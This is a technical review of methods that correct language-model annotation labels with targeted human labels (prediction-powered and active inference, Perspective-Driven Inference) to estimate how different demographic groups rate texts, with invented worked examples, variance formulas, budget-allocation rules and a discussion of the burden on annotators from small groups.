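# Directing human labelling to the groups that language models represent worst: methods, gains and the cost to annotators

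## Background: labels from people, labels from models, and why groups matter

Annotation means reading texts and giving each one a label or a rating according to written instructions. Annotators are usually paid. A political scientist who wants to know how often candidates attack their opponents can have annotators mark every campaign statement as negative or not, and then compare parties or years. Developers of language models also use labels, both to train models and to test finished ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and choose the one they prefer, and the developers train the model on those choices.

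Research assistants and subject experts used to read and label the texts, and later so did crowd workers, who label short items on online platforms for small payments. Large collections had too much text for any of them to label, so researchers would label a part by hand and train a program to imitate the result. With a language model, they can skip that step. They put the instructions and the text into a prompt and get back a model label, which is the rating a language model gives a text in place of a person. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on this practice in computational social science and found that 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions.

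Much of the appeal of model labels is their price and speed. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowd labels for one example cost about £0.41, against an estimate of at most a quarter of a US cent for a self-hosted model. The saving depends on the model, and the estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial one, was about $0.36. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), three models each annotated 64 transcripts in 10 to 30 minutes. The whole model-assisted workflow took 24 hours, against an estimated 69 hours for full manual annotation. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, crowd labels cost about $41 per 100 examples. The study also cautions that the price a user pays for a model leaves out energy and other costs.

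On many tasks the quality of model labels is now also good. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled texts from 14 political science studies themselves and had 13 models and 165 crowd workers apply the same instructions. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed best with one another, their agreement averaged 0.61, and every model but the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' agreement with one another fell to 0.28, and the models' agreement with them fell to between 0.29 and 0.44. The crowd workers agreed with the researchers less than the models did. For tasks like these, it is hard to defend human labels on quality alone, at least if the labels of three doctoral students at one university are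 the right standard.

Small labelling errors can still lead to wrong conclusions. Baumann and colleagues ran 37 labelling tasks from published studies through 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the best models they had in 2025 led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. Errors that differ between groups are especially harmful, because a model that rates one party's texts a little too harshly creates an apparent difference between parties where none exists. One remedy is to buy a small number of human labels and use them to correct the many model labels, a technique called prediction-powered inference (PPI). Researchers who use PPI have to decide which people to ask for labels.

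### When annotators disagree

Nakamura and colleagues trace much of the disagreement in their study to unclear texts and instructions. When they rewrote one vague set of instructions, agreement among the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Clearer instructions would probably not raise agreement as much on a subjective rating task, where reasonable people differ and no single answer is correct.

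In POPQUORN, a public dataset that records who its annotators are, eight people rated the offensiveness of this Reddit comment from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (very offensive): "Women's studies is dumb though, stop defending your degree?" Four gave it a 5, three a 1 and one a 3. The average, 3.25, is close to only one of these ratings. Age seems to matter here, since the four annotators under 45 averaged 4.5 and the four older ones 2.0, but one of the older annotators, in their early fifties, also chose 5.

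In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) chose this example to illustrate disagreement, so it doesn't show how often people disagree this much. The differences between groups are smaller in the 1,000 offensiveness ratings they drew from the dataset. Men gave an average rating of 1.77 and women 1.58, and ratings also varied significantly with age and education.

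Researchers long treated such a spread as noise. They took the majority vote as the "gold label", or they fitted statistical models in which every text has one hidden true label and annotators differ only in how reliably they report it. On the Reddit comment, a majority vote would return a 5 and discard the ratings of three people who found nothing offensive in it. Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, note that this practice can exclude minority views. Choosing annotators at random does not solve the problem, because most of the labels will then come from people who hold the majority view. Van der Meer and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotator matters as much as the choice of text.

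The alternative is called perspectivism. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes its supporters as treating disagreement as information worth keeping. If older and younger readers interpret the same sentence differently, that difference is part of what a study of offensiveness should measure.

Some disagreement is still error. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) separates variation between plausible views from mistakes caused by misread guidelines or inattention. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time across four tasks, so part of any spread in labels comes from annotators' own inconsistency. They also warn against expecting too much of group labels. Ratings of hate speech and toxicity vary with annotators' gender,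 race, age and politics, but demographic traits do not consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar. A gap between two group averages is also a poor guide to any one member's views, as the fifty-something who chose 5 shows.

### What an average over everyone conceals

Suppose three groups of annotators and a language model rate the same texts for offensiveness on the five-point scale. The model gives each text one label, so its average is the same whichever group we compare it with. The numbers below are invented.

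| Group | Share of annotators | Average human rating | Average model label | Model minus human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1.90 | 2.00 | +0.10 |
| B | 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 10% | 3.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| Everyone | 100% | 2.03 | 2.00 | −0.03 |

The model is wrong by a full point for group C, but a researcher who checked only the bottom row would think it was nearly perfect. Group C makes up only a tenth of the total, so its error of 1.00 contributes only 0.10 to the overall figure, and the small opposite error for group A cancels most of that.

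The third column shows the group mean, which is the average rating that annotators in one group would give. For group g, this is θ_g = E(H | d ∈ g), where H is a human rating and d is the demographic profile of the annotator who gave it. Mehrotra and colleagues estimate this mean for every group instead of a single mean for the whole population.

Researchers work within a labelling budget, the total number of human labels they can buy, which is usually far smaller than the number they would like. They therefore have to estimate a group's average rating from a sample, and the estimate may be wrong. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate is. It is a range calculated by a procedure that should capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the sampling. For a plain average of n human ratings, the range extends about 1.96 × s/√n on either side, where s is the standard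 deviation, a measure of how much the ratings vary. With s = 1.2, a group that supplies 140 labels gets an interval of ±0.20. A group that supplies 20 gets ±0.53, which for group C is a range from about 2.5 to 3.5.

Such an interval is useful only if its coverage matches its stated level. Coverage is the share of repeated trials in which the interval contains the true value, so a 95% interval should contain it in about 19 trials out of 20. A narrow interval can have almost no coverage. For example, ten thousand model labels would give a very narrow interval around 2.00 for group C, which would almost never include the true value of 3.00.

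To measure coverage, Mehrotra and colleagues draw repeated samples from existing human ratings and treat the group mean in the full data as the truth. They run 20 trials, so each miss lowers coverage by five percentage points. They also report the average absolute gap, in percentage points, between the estimate and that group mean, here called the estimation error. Coverage can be high even when this error is large, because a wide interval may contain the true mean while the estimate at its centre is far from it.

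### Uniform, fixed and adaptive sampling

The simplest way to spend the budget is uniform sampling, in which every pair of one text and one annotator has the same chance of receiving a human label. With a budget of 200, groups A, B and C supply about 140, 40 and 20 labels. Survey researchers face the same shortage of data from small groups. According to Pew Research Center's *When surveying small populations, some approaches are more inclusive than others*, a national sample of 1,000 Americans contains too few Muslims or Korean Americans for reliable estimates. Steven Thompson's *Adaptive Sampling in Behavioral Surveys* describes a national survey of sexual behaviour in the United States, prompted largely by concern about AIDS, in which only 6 of 3,432 respondents reported a positive HIV test.

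The established way to study a small group is to oversample it, which means giving its members a higher chance of selection than everybody else. To look closely at Hispanic Americans in June 2016, Pew included 543 of them in a sample of 2,245, up from 291 of 2,254 in its previous survey, according to Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results*. In the US government's health survey of 1988–94, Black Americans and Mexican Americans each made up 30% of a sample of about 40,000, according to CDC's *National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey*. The researchers choose these proportions before each survey begins.

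Weighting keeps the extra respondents from distorting the overall result. Suppose the researcher in the invented example buys 100 labels from group A, 40 from B and 60 from C. The interval for group C narrows from ±0.53 to ±0.30, and the one for group A widens from ±0.20 to ±0.24. A raw average of all 200 labels would be about 2.25, which is too high because group C supplies 30% of the labels but makes up only 10% of the population. Counting each group C label as a third of a label, and each group A label as 1.4, brings the average back to 2.03. Where researchers can identify a group's members in advance, the main decision left is how heavily to oversample the group. This is because they often want good figures for several groups as well as for the total, according to the abstract of *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys*.

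Fixed oversampling requires the researcher to know beforehand which group needs the extra labels, and with a language model that may be a guess. A researcher who oversamples older people, expecting the model to misjudge them, gains little if the model's errors depend on education instead. In adaptive sampling, the researcher uses early results rather than a guess, changing the chances of selection as the labels come in. *Stratified Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989) contrasts this with the classical design, in which the researcher can draw the whole sample before the survey because the answers don't affect who is selected. An adaptive survey of drug use might interview some people in every district, then send most of the remaining interviewers to the districts where the first round found the most use.

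That flexibility tends to make the ordinary estimate too low. If a district's first few residents happen to report little drug use, the district will get few further interviews, so the misleadingly low figure stands. A misleadingly high figure leads to more interviews, which bring it closer to the true value. Thompson notes that unbiased estimates are still available, but they have to account for how the sample was chosen.

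*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) applies the same idea to data that a machine-learning model has already labelled. Its method spends the budget mainly on items where the model is likely to be wrong, and still produces valid confidence intervals. PPI is the special case in which every item has the same chance of a human label. Perspective-Driven Inference (PDI), introduced by Mehrotra and colleagues, applies the idea to choosing annotators. After a uniform first round, it requests more of the remaining labels from annotators in groups for which it predicts large model errors.

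For group C in the example, this would mean perhaps 10 labels in a first round of 100, then a larger share of the second hundred if those 10 reveal the problem. Ten ratings are little evidence for such a decision, which raises the question of whether concentrating labels in this way improves what researchers know about the group the model serves worst, and whether it does so better than a fixed oversample. The burden on that group's members also matters. Nobody can tell them at the outset how many labels they will be asked for, and Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that they will often belong to groups that are already marginalised. On a task such as rating offensiveness, more labels can mean more hours of reading abuse.

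## Theory: how an error predictor chooses whom to ask

PDI combines a rule for choosing which human labels to buy with a formula that uses those labels to correct the model. The rule affects how precise each group's estimate is. The formula is meant to prevent bias, even when the labels are poorly chosen.

Both work on pairs of one text and one annotator. In their tests, Mehrotra and colleagues start with about 1,000 pairs and buy 200 human labels. Demographic details such as the annotator's gender and age are on record for these pairs.

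1. A language model labels every pair. The prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 5 and may include ten rated examples. It may also describe the annotator (persona prompting). Otherwise it contains nothing about the annotator, and the model label has to stand in for everyone who reads the text.
2. The researcher spends the burn-in, here 100 labels, on pairs chosen uniformly at random.
3. For each of these pairs, the researcher squares the gap between the human rating and the model label, and trains the error predictor to predict this squared error from the annotator's demographic profile.
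4. The error predictor supplies a predicted error for the other pairs, and the researcher sets their chances of selection in proportion to it.
5. The researcher smooths these chances by mixing them with the uniform distribution, which gets a weight of 10%. Every pair therefore keeps some chance of selection.
6. The researcher buys a batch of labels at those chances, refits the error predictor with the new labels included, and repeats. Three batches use up the remaining 100 labels.
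7. Within each group, a weighted formula corrects the model labels with the human ones, and a bootstrap supplies the confidence interval.

The error predictor consists of gradient-boosted trees. A single decision tree sorts annotators into groups by yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are 50 or older and whether they have a college degree, and predicts for each annotator the average squared error of their group. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, fitting each to the remaining prediction error. Trees can detect combinations that the researcher didn't specify, such as large errors for older men only, but they need data to do so, and the burn-in provides little. In the politeness test, uniform sampling produced about nine ratings from people aged 50 or older per 200 labels, so a burn-in of 100 would contain about five.

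The predictor does not take the text as input, so annotators with the same profile have the same predicted error on every text, whether it is a greeting or an insult.

### Why a poor model does not bias the estimate

For pair i, let H_i be the human rating, f_i the model label and π_i the chance that the researcher buys the human rating. Let ξ_i equal 1 if the researcher does buy it and 0 if not. Zrnic and Candès estimate a mean over n pairs as

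θ̂ = (1/n) Σ [ f_i + (H_i − f_i) · ξ_i/π_i ]

Every pair contributes its model label. A pair with a human rating also contributes a correction, which is the rating minus the label, divided by the pair's chance of selection (inverse-probability weighting). If a pair had a one-in-four chance of selection, its correction counts four times, because it represents itself and three similar pairs that were not selected.

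To see that the estimate is unbiased, take a single pair and average over the two things that can happen to it. With probability π the researcher buys the rating, and the pair contributes f + (H − f)/π. With probability 1 − π it contributes only f. The average contribution is

π · [f + (H − f)/π] + (1 − π) · f = f + (H − f) = H

The model label cancels out, so f does not have to be close to H. The derivation requires π to be the true chance of selection and to be greater than zero.

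Suppose the human rating is 3, the model label is 2 and the chance of selection is 0.25. The pair contributes 2 + 1/0.25 = 6 a quarter of the time and 2 the rest of the time, which averages 3. If the model label were 5, the pair would contribute 5 − 2/0.25 = −3 a quarter of the time and 5 the rest of the time, which still averages 3. Contributions of 6 and −3 fall outside the rating scale of 1 to 5. The average over many draws is right, but any single draw can be far off, and a worse model label makes the draws vary more.

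The variance measures how far off. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, a paper on how to carry out such draws, give the part that each pair contributes as (H − f)² · (1 − π)/π. In the example this is 3 when the model label is 2, and 12 when it is 5. For the estimate as a whole, the formula from Zrnic and Candès is

Var(θ̂) = (1/n) · { Var(H) + E[ (H − f)² · (1/π − 1) ] }

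Var(H) would remain even if the researcher had a human rating for every pair, because the n pairs are only a sample of texts and readers. The rest of the variance depends on how well the model predicts human ratings and on whom the researcher asks.

By the same formula, raising a pair's chance of selection reduces the variance more when the model label is further from the human rating. Raising the chance from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers 1/π − 1 from 9 to 4. This reduces the pair's contribution to the variance by 5 if the model label is a full point off, but by only 0.2 if it is a fifth of a point off. In both cases, the change requires an extra tenth of a human label on average. If the model label and the human rating agree exactly, collecting the rating does not reduce the variance.

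A researcher who knew all the errors would keep moving chances from pairs with small errors to pairs with large ones until no further move helped. At that point each chance is proportional to the size of the error, |H − f|. Since nobody knows H beforehand, Zrnic and Candès substitute the error that one would expect from the available information X:

π ∝ √E[ (H − f)² | X ]

An annotator's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of their predicted squared error, so an annotator whose predicted squared error is four times as large is twice as likely to be selected. This rule gives the most precise estimate of the mean over everyone, but it may not be the best way to divide labels among groups when the researcher wants a good estimate for each group.

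### A worked example

Suppose that eight pairs belong to annotators aged 50 or older, and that the researcher can afford three human labels for them on average. The error predictor predicts a squared error of 0.5 for annotators with a college degree and 2.0 for those without. The square roots are about 0.71 and 1.41, so the annotators without a degree should have twice the chance of selection. Chances of 0.25 and 0.50 fit the budget, since 4 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.50 = 3. For simplicity, the example omits smoothing, which would change these chances to about 0.26 and 0.49. The numbers are invented, and the table includes the human ratings that the researcher never sees.

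| Pair | College degree | Human rating | Model label | Chance of selection | Selected | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | No | 2 |
| 2 | Yes | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | No | 2 |
| 3 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | Yes | 1 + 0/0.25 = 1 |
| 4 | Yes | 3 | 2 | 0.25 | No | 2 |
| 5 | No | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | Yes | 2 + 2/0.50 = 6 |
| 6 | No | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | No | 2 |
| 7 | No | 5 | 3 | 0.50 | Yes | 3 + 2/0.50 = 7 |
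| 8 | No | 4 | 3 | 0.50 | No | 3 |

The contributions add up to 25, so the estimate is 25/8, or about 3.13. The true mean is 3.00, and the average model label is 2.13. The plain average of the three human ratings, 3.33, is too high because annotators without a degree gave higher ratings and supplied two of the three labels.

The estimate would have been worse, at 3.63, if pair 4 had been drawn in place of pair 3. The model is only one point off on pair 4, but the annotator's low chance of selection multiplies that error by four. Over all possible draws, the estimates average exactly 3.00, with a standard deviation of 0.45. If every pair had the same chance of selection, 0.375, the average would still be 3.00, but the standard deviation would be 0.54. The error predictor lowers the standard deviation only because it is right about education.

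### How much weight the model labels get

In the formula above, the model labels count in full. If they are bad enough, the researcher would do better to ignore them and average the human ratings. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem for PPI with a tuning weight λ that multiplies the model label wherever it occurs. With unequal chances of selection, each pair then contributes

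λf + (H − λf) · ξ/π

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 only the human ratings remain. Values in between discount the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies PPI to the evaluation of language systems, notes that the PPI estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. The researcher is therefore free to choose the λ that gives the smallest variance. For a mean with uniform sampling, n labelled items and N unlabelled ones, Angelopoulos and colleagues derive

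λ = Cov(H, f) / [ (1 + n/N) · Var(f) ]

The covariance is large when the model labels rise and fall with the human ratings, and close to zero when the two are unrelated. In one of their simulations, each prediction was the true value plus random noise, and the true values had a variance of 1. When n is small compared with N, the formula gives a λ of about 0.99, 0.5 and 0.2 for noise with standard deviations of 0.1, 1 and 2, respectively. The tuned estimate performed like ordinary PPI at the lowest noise level, like human labels alone at the highest, and better than both at the middle level.

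PDI applies this method separately within each group, so the model labels can count heavily for one group and lightly for another. Mehrotra and colleagues replace the ordinary averages in PPI++ with weighted ones:

θ̂_g = H̄_lab + λ · ( f̄_unlab − f̄_lab )

Here H̄_lab and f̄_lab are the average human rating and the average model label over the pairs with a human rating, with each pair weighted by 1/π. f̄_unlab is the average model label over the remaining pairs, with each weighted by 1/(1 − π). The weights are needed because standard PPI assumes that everyone has the same chance of selection. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that if the chance depends on people's characteristics, the estimate may not settle on the true value even in a very large sample.

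For the draw in the table, H̄_lab is 2.75, f̄_lab is 1.75 and f̄_unlab is 2.25. The estimate is therefore 2.75 if λ is 0, 3.00 if λ is 0.5 and 3.25 if λ is 1. The numbers are invented, and the middle value is exactly right only by coincidence.

The weighted averages in PDI also differ from the simpler formula in that they divide by the sum of the weights (the Hájek approach) instead of the number of pairs (the Horvitz–Thompson approach). *Causal inference in network experiments* (2023) reviews both and describes Hájek's as a refinement. The difference matters when a researcher uses a separate random draw to decide whether each pair gets labelled, because the number of labels then varies. A researcher who expects three labels may get one or five. If the model rates everything too low, each extra label adds another upward correction under the simpler formula, so the estimate rises with the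 number of labels.

Skalnes and Oberst measured this effect. In simulated data with a predictor that was one unit too high for every item, fixing the number of labels in advance reduced the typical error of the estimate by 30% compared with coin flips. It made no significant difference with an unbiased predictor, or on the datasets that Zrnic and Candès had used, where the two kinds of draw came within 2% of each other. The problem therefore seems small for a realistic predictor, though a language model that misjudges a whole group in one direction is closer to the simulated predictor that was always too high.

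PDI's formula largely avoids this problem. If the model labels in the table were all one point higher, f̄_lab and f̄_unlab would both rise by one point and the estimate would stay the same. So an error that is constant across a group does not change the group's estimate.

The error predictor in PDI predicts squared error, which includes any constant error. Suppose the model were exactly one point too low for every rating by a group. A handful of labels would be enough to correct it, but the predicted squared error would remain at 1 and PDI would keep selecting that group for labelling. This is an extreme case, since real errors are never so regular. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that squared error also rises when members of a group disagree. PDI will therefore oversample a divided group even if the model represents its average view well. This is less wasteful than it sounds, because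 estimating a divided group's mean takes more ratings.

PDI uses the bootstrap to calculate the confidence interval. It picks pairs from the group at random, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the estimate from this set. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) describes a bootstrap for PPI that includes a first round of resampling to choose λ.

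### Where the method comes from

Researchers had the idea of correcting easily obtained predictions with a few measurements that are harder to obtain long before language models existed. Skalnes and Oberst trace it to three fields that developed it separately: survey sampling, where the "generalized difference estimator" dates from 1976; causal inference, where a version for missing data appeared in 1994; and machine learning, where it became PPI in 2023. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025), a review of inference from predicted data, adds a machine-learning forerunner from 2020 called post-prediction inference.

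The formula in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) was therefore not entirely new, and the paper describes its results as generalising tools from survey sampling. Its main advance was to assume nothing about the model. Earlier corrections of machine-learning predictions had required assumptions about how the predictions related to the truth, which researchers can't easily check for a commercial language model whose training they know little about.

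Zrnic and Candès's "Active statistical inference" replaced PPI's uniform sampling with targeted sampling in 2024. One test used a Pew survey, taken after the 2020 presidential election, on how Americans viewed the candidates' messaging. A model predicted each person's answer from details such as age, education and party, and the method mostly collected answers from people whose responses the model was unsure about. It needed about 25% fewer answers than PPI with uniform sampling to reach an equally narrow confidence interval. It needed over 60% fewer labels in a study of age and income in census data, and 20–25% fewer in a study of protein structures.

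They also developed a sequential version, which updates the model and the sampling rule as labels arrive. PDI's batches follow the same logic.

To apply active inference to language models, a researcher needs a sign of when the model is likely to be wrong. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) use the model's own stated confidence. Their method, confidence-driven inference, asks the model to label each text and then to state the probability that the label is correct. As human labels come in, boosted trees learn to predict the label's squared error from this probability, and the method selects texts for human labelling with probability proportional to the square root of the predicted error. The researchers suggest refitting the trees after every 50 or 100 human labels.

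They tested the method with GPT-4o on five quantities in three settings. The settings were the effect of certain phrases on the politeness of online requests, the stance of news headlines on global warming, and the political leaning of news articles. The method needed about 250 to 750 human labels to match the precision of 1,000, a saving of at least a quarter in each setting. With 500 labels, its 90% intervals contained the true value at least 91% of the time.

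GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators better in the global warming task than in the other two settings. Yet when the researchers used only the model's labels to estimate the relationship between a headline's stance and its use of words such as "expert" and "proven", they got the wrong direction, and the 90% interval never contained the true value.

It is harder to say how much of the saving came from choosing texts well. The researchers express precision as an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a model. With 500 labels, confidence-driven inference raised the effective sample size by between 30% and 319%. The non-adaptive comparison, which sampled texts uniformly, ranged from a loss of 17% to a gain of 61%. But that comparison also fixed λ at 1, so it lacked both the targeting and the protection against poor model labels. For the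 share of right-leaning articles, the gains were similar, at 64% with confidence-driven inference and 61% with the non-adaptive method.

Gligorić and colleagues also added random noise to the confidence scores in the global warming task, which makes the scores less useful for choosing texts. The gain shrank as the noise increased, but it stayed above that of the non-adaptive method at every noise level. They attribute this remaining advantage to λ, which suggests that λ is an important part of the gain. The 25% saving is therefore good evidence for the method as a whole, but weaker evidence for selection by predicted error, the part that PDI uses.

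Confidence-driven inference treats human labels as the gold standard, although its creators note that reasonable annotators can disagree. On a subjective task, when the prompt contains no information about the annotator, the model gives a single confidence score for its label on each text. That score may indicate that the text is difficult, but it can't show that older readers will interpret it differently from younger ones.

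PDI, which shares an author with the earlier method, replaces the confidence score with the annotator's demographic profile, so it targets groups of people rather than difficult texts. The predictor therefore no longer uses information about the text. Mehrotra and colleagues describe it as deliberately simple and suggest adding text features later. Adding them seems sensible, since older and younger annotators presumably rate most bland sentences alike, and labels for those sentences are of little use.

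### What the guarantees assume

The proof of unbiasedness requires the true chance of selection for every pair. The researcher controls whom to ask, but some people may not answer. If annotators without a degree decline half of the requests in the worked example, their real chance of supplying a rating is 0.25, not 0.50, and their ratings should count four times instead of twice. Gligorić and colleagues state that they assume the researcher has full control over the annotation process, and that the conclusions may be misleading otherwise.

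On an unpleasant task, this assumption may well fail. If the people most upset by abusive comments are the most likely to stop rating them, the remaining ratings will make the group seem less offended than it is. Adjusting for how often each group drops out wouldn't fix this, because the people who leave differ from those with the same profile who stay.

A pair's actual chance of selection can differ from the intended one. Suppose a researcher flips a weighted coin for each pair and repeats the whole draw until it yields exactly the budgeted number of labels. Discarding the other draws slightly changes each pair's chance of selection. According to Skalnes and Oberst, the resulting bias disappears as samples grow, and an algorithm can adjust the coins' weights to give exactly the intended chances.

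Every pair must have some chance of selection, because the model's error on a pair cannot be measured if that pair can never receive a human rating. Very small chances are allowed but risky, because they create very large weights. Smoothing limits the weights by setting a minimum chance. If a researcher had 200 labels to allocate among 1,000 pairs in a single round, the uniform chance would be 0.2, and giving it a 10% share would keep every chance at 0.02 or above and every weight at 50 or below. PDI also needs a maximum chance below 1, because it divides by 1 − π for pairs without a human rating, so a pair that was almost certain to be selected but wasn't would also get a very large weight.

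Other guarantees hold only in large samples. The simple formula is exactly unbiased at any sample size if λ is fixed in advance. But PDI estimates λ from the data and divides by a sum of weights that varies from draw to draw, and either step can introduce a small bias that fades as labels accumulate. The guarantee that λ never makes the estimate less precise also holds only in large samples. In the politeness test, PDI collected only about 12 labels per trial from people aged 50 or older, so both λ and the interval for that group must depend a good deal on chance.

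For a mean, Zrnic and Candès offer an alternative that is valid at any sample size, as long as the ratings fall within known limits and the chances of selection never fall below a fixed minimum. A five-point scale with smoothing meets both conditions. The resulting interval is more conservative, so it covers the true mean more often than its stated level.

Under adaptive sampling, early ratings influence which later ones the researcher buys, so the labels are not independent. Zrnic and Candès prove that their sequential intervals are still valid in large samples if each decision uses only information from earlier steps and the sampling rule gradually stabilises. With three batches, a rule has little time to stabilise. Their proof is also for a standard interval based on the normal distribution, whereas PDI uses a bootstrap. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that the inverse-probability weights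 make the bootstrap valid under adaptive sampling. This is plausible, but the weights alone correct only bias, and an interval can still be too narrow if it treats dependent observations as independent.

Independence can also fail because two pairs may involve the same annotator, while the theory treats the pairs as separate draws from one population. Someone who is strict about offensive language will be strict on every text, so twenty ratings from one person give much less information about a group than one rating from each of twenty people. This matters most for the groups that PDI is meant to help. When a platform has only a few older annotators, requesting more labels from older people means asking the same few again. The interval will then be too narrow unless the bootstrap resamples annotators, each with all their ratings, instead of single ratings.

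## Theory: how a labelling budget should be divided among groups

The best way to divide a labelling budget among groups depends on what the researcher wants to learn about them. The square-root rule of Zrnic and Candès suits estimating a single mean over everyone.

Suppose the groups do not overlap. Within each group, the uncertainty that remains after correction comes mostly from the residuals, the gaps H − λf between a human rating and the discounted model label. Let s be the standard deviation of these residuals, here called the residual spread. With n human labels, the group's estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of about s/√n. (This ignores the uncertainty in the average model label, which is small when model labels far outnumber human ones.)

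One more label reduces a group's variance, s²/n, by about s²/n². How much that reduction is worth depends on the aim.

- **The overall mean.** A group that makes up a share w of the population contributes w²s²/n to the variance of the overall mean. An extra label reduces this by about w²s²/n². If the reduction were larger in one group than in another, moving a label would help, so the best division makes it equal everywhere. That happens when n is proportional to w × s, the group's size times its residual spread.
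- **The smallest sum of group variances.** The weights drop out, and n is proportional to s alone. The same division is best for measuring the difference between two groups, because the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances.
- **Equal precision.** For s²/n to be the same in every group, n has to be proportional to s². This division also does the most for the group with the least precise estimate.

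Statisticians call dividing a budget in proportion to each group's spread Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published the method in 1934. Survey researchers usually use the name for the version that also includes group size. *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation* (Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub, 2025) uses it for the version based on spread alone, because the paper adds up the group variances without weighting them.

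They also show that the last two aims are special cases of minimising the p-norm of the list of group variances, where the researcher chooses p to be at least 1. The p-norm is the sum of the variances when p is 1 and the largest variance when p is infinite. The best number of labels for each group is proportional to s raised to the power 2p/(p + 1). This exponent is 1 when p is 1, 4/3 when p is 2, and approaches 2 as p grows and the worst-off group counts for more. Their s is the spread of the human data because their setting has no model labels, but when there are model labels, s is the residual spread.

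### One budget, five divisions

Suppose a researcher can buy 200 human yes-or-no labels to divide between a large group of 9,000 items and a small group of 1,000. The model mislabels 10% of the large group's items and 30% of the small group's. Each wrong label has a squared error of 1, so the mean squared errors are 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose also that wrong yeses and wrong noes are equally common within each group, so the model's errors average to zero, and that its labels count in full (λ = 1). The residual variance s² then equals the mean squared error, so s is 0.32 in the large group and 0.55 in the small one.

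| Division | Labels proportional to | Large group | Small group | Standard error, large | Standard error, small | Standard error, overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | size | 180 | 20 | 0.024 | 0.122 | 0.0245 |
| Square-root rule | size × s | 168 | 32 | 0.024 | 0.097 | 0.0240 |
| PDI's printed rule, without burn-in | size × s² | 150 | 50 | 0.026 | 0.077 | 0.0245 |
| Smallest summed variance | s | 73 | 127 | 0.037 | 0.049 | 0.0337 |
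| Equal precision | s² | 50 | 150 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.0405 |

With uniform sampling, the small group's interval is about ±24 percentage points, too wide for most purposes. Equal precision narrows it to ±9 points, but raises the standard error of the overall mean by about two-thirds. The square-root rule estimates the overall mean best of the five, but improves on uniform sampling by only 2%.

PDI's printed rule gives the overall mean exactly the same precision as uniform sampling. If a group's number of labels, n, is proportional to ws², its contribution to the variance, w²s²/n, is proportional to w, and the contributions add up to the same total as under uniform sampling. So the rule makes the small group's estimate more precise without making the overall mean less precise, but it slightly widens the large group's interval. This is a reasonable trade-off for a researcher who worries mainly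 about the groups that the model serves worst, even though the rule is not the best one for any of the three aims.

PDI also favours larger groups, because it sets a chance of selection for each pair of text and annotator, so a group's total still depends on how many pairs it has. In the example, the small group has a tenth of the items and receives a quarter of the labels. To receive half, it would need nine times the squared error of the large group, so the model would have to be wrong on 90% of the small group's items. A researcher who wants equal precision could divide each pair's predicted squared error by the size of its group, which would give the large group 50 labels and the small group 150, instead of 150 and 50.

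The burn-in reduces the shift further. If the first 100 labels are sampled uniformly, they split 90/10, and only the second 100 can follow the predicted errors. The second 100 split 75/25, for a total of 165/35, or about 166/34 with the 10% smoothing. The small group's standard error is then about 0.095, close to what the square-root rule would achieve without a burn-in.

The larger shifts may also be impossible if a dataset has too few ratings from a group. In the politeness test by Mehrotra and colleagues, the 1,000 ratings must have included only about 46 from people aged 50 or older, judging by their share under uniform sampling. If ratings varied by a similar amount within each of the three age groups, equal precision would take about 67 labels from each. A new study could collect more ratings from older people, but none of these ways of dividing the budget accounts for the annotators'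 time or distress.

### Estimating the spreads

Nobody knows s before collecting labels, and a few labels give only a rough estimate of it. With normally distributed residuals, a variance estimated from ten labels is typically off by almost half its true value.

Aznag and colleagues propose an algorithm, Variance-UCB, for cases where the groups' spreads are not known in advance. After each label, it calculates an upper confidence bound on every group's spread, which is a deliberately high estimate that falls as labels accumulate. It raises this bound to a power that depends on the chosen aim, divides by the number of labels the group already has, and takes the next label from the group with the highest result. A group with few labels has a high bound, so it keeps receiving labels until its spread is better known.

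PDI makes no such allowance for uncertainty. If a small group's first few ratings happen to match the model labels, the error predictor may predict small errors for the whole group. Most of the labels that could correct this mistake would then come from the 10% uniform share.

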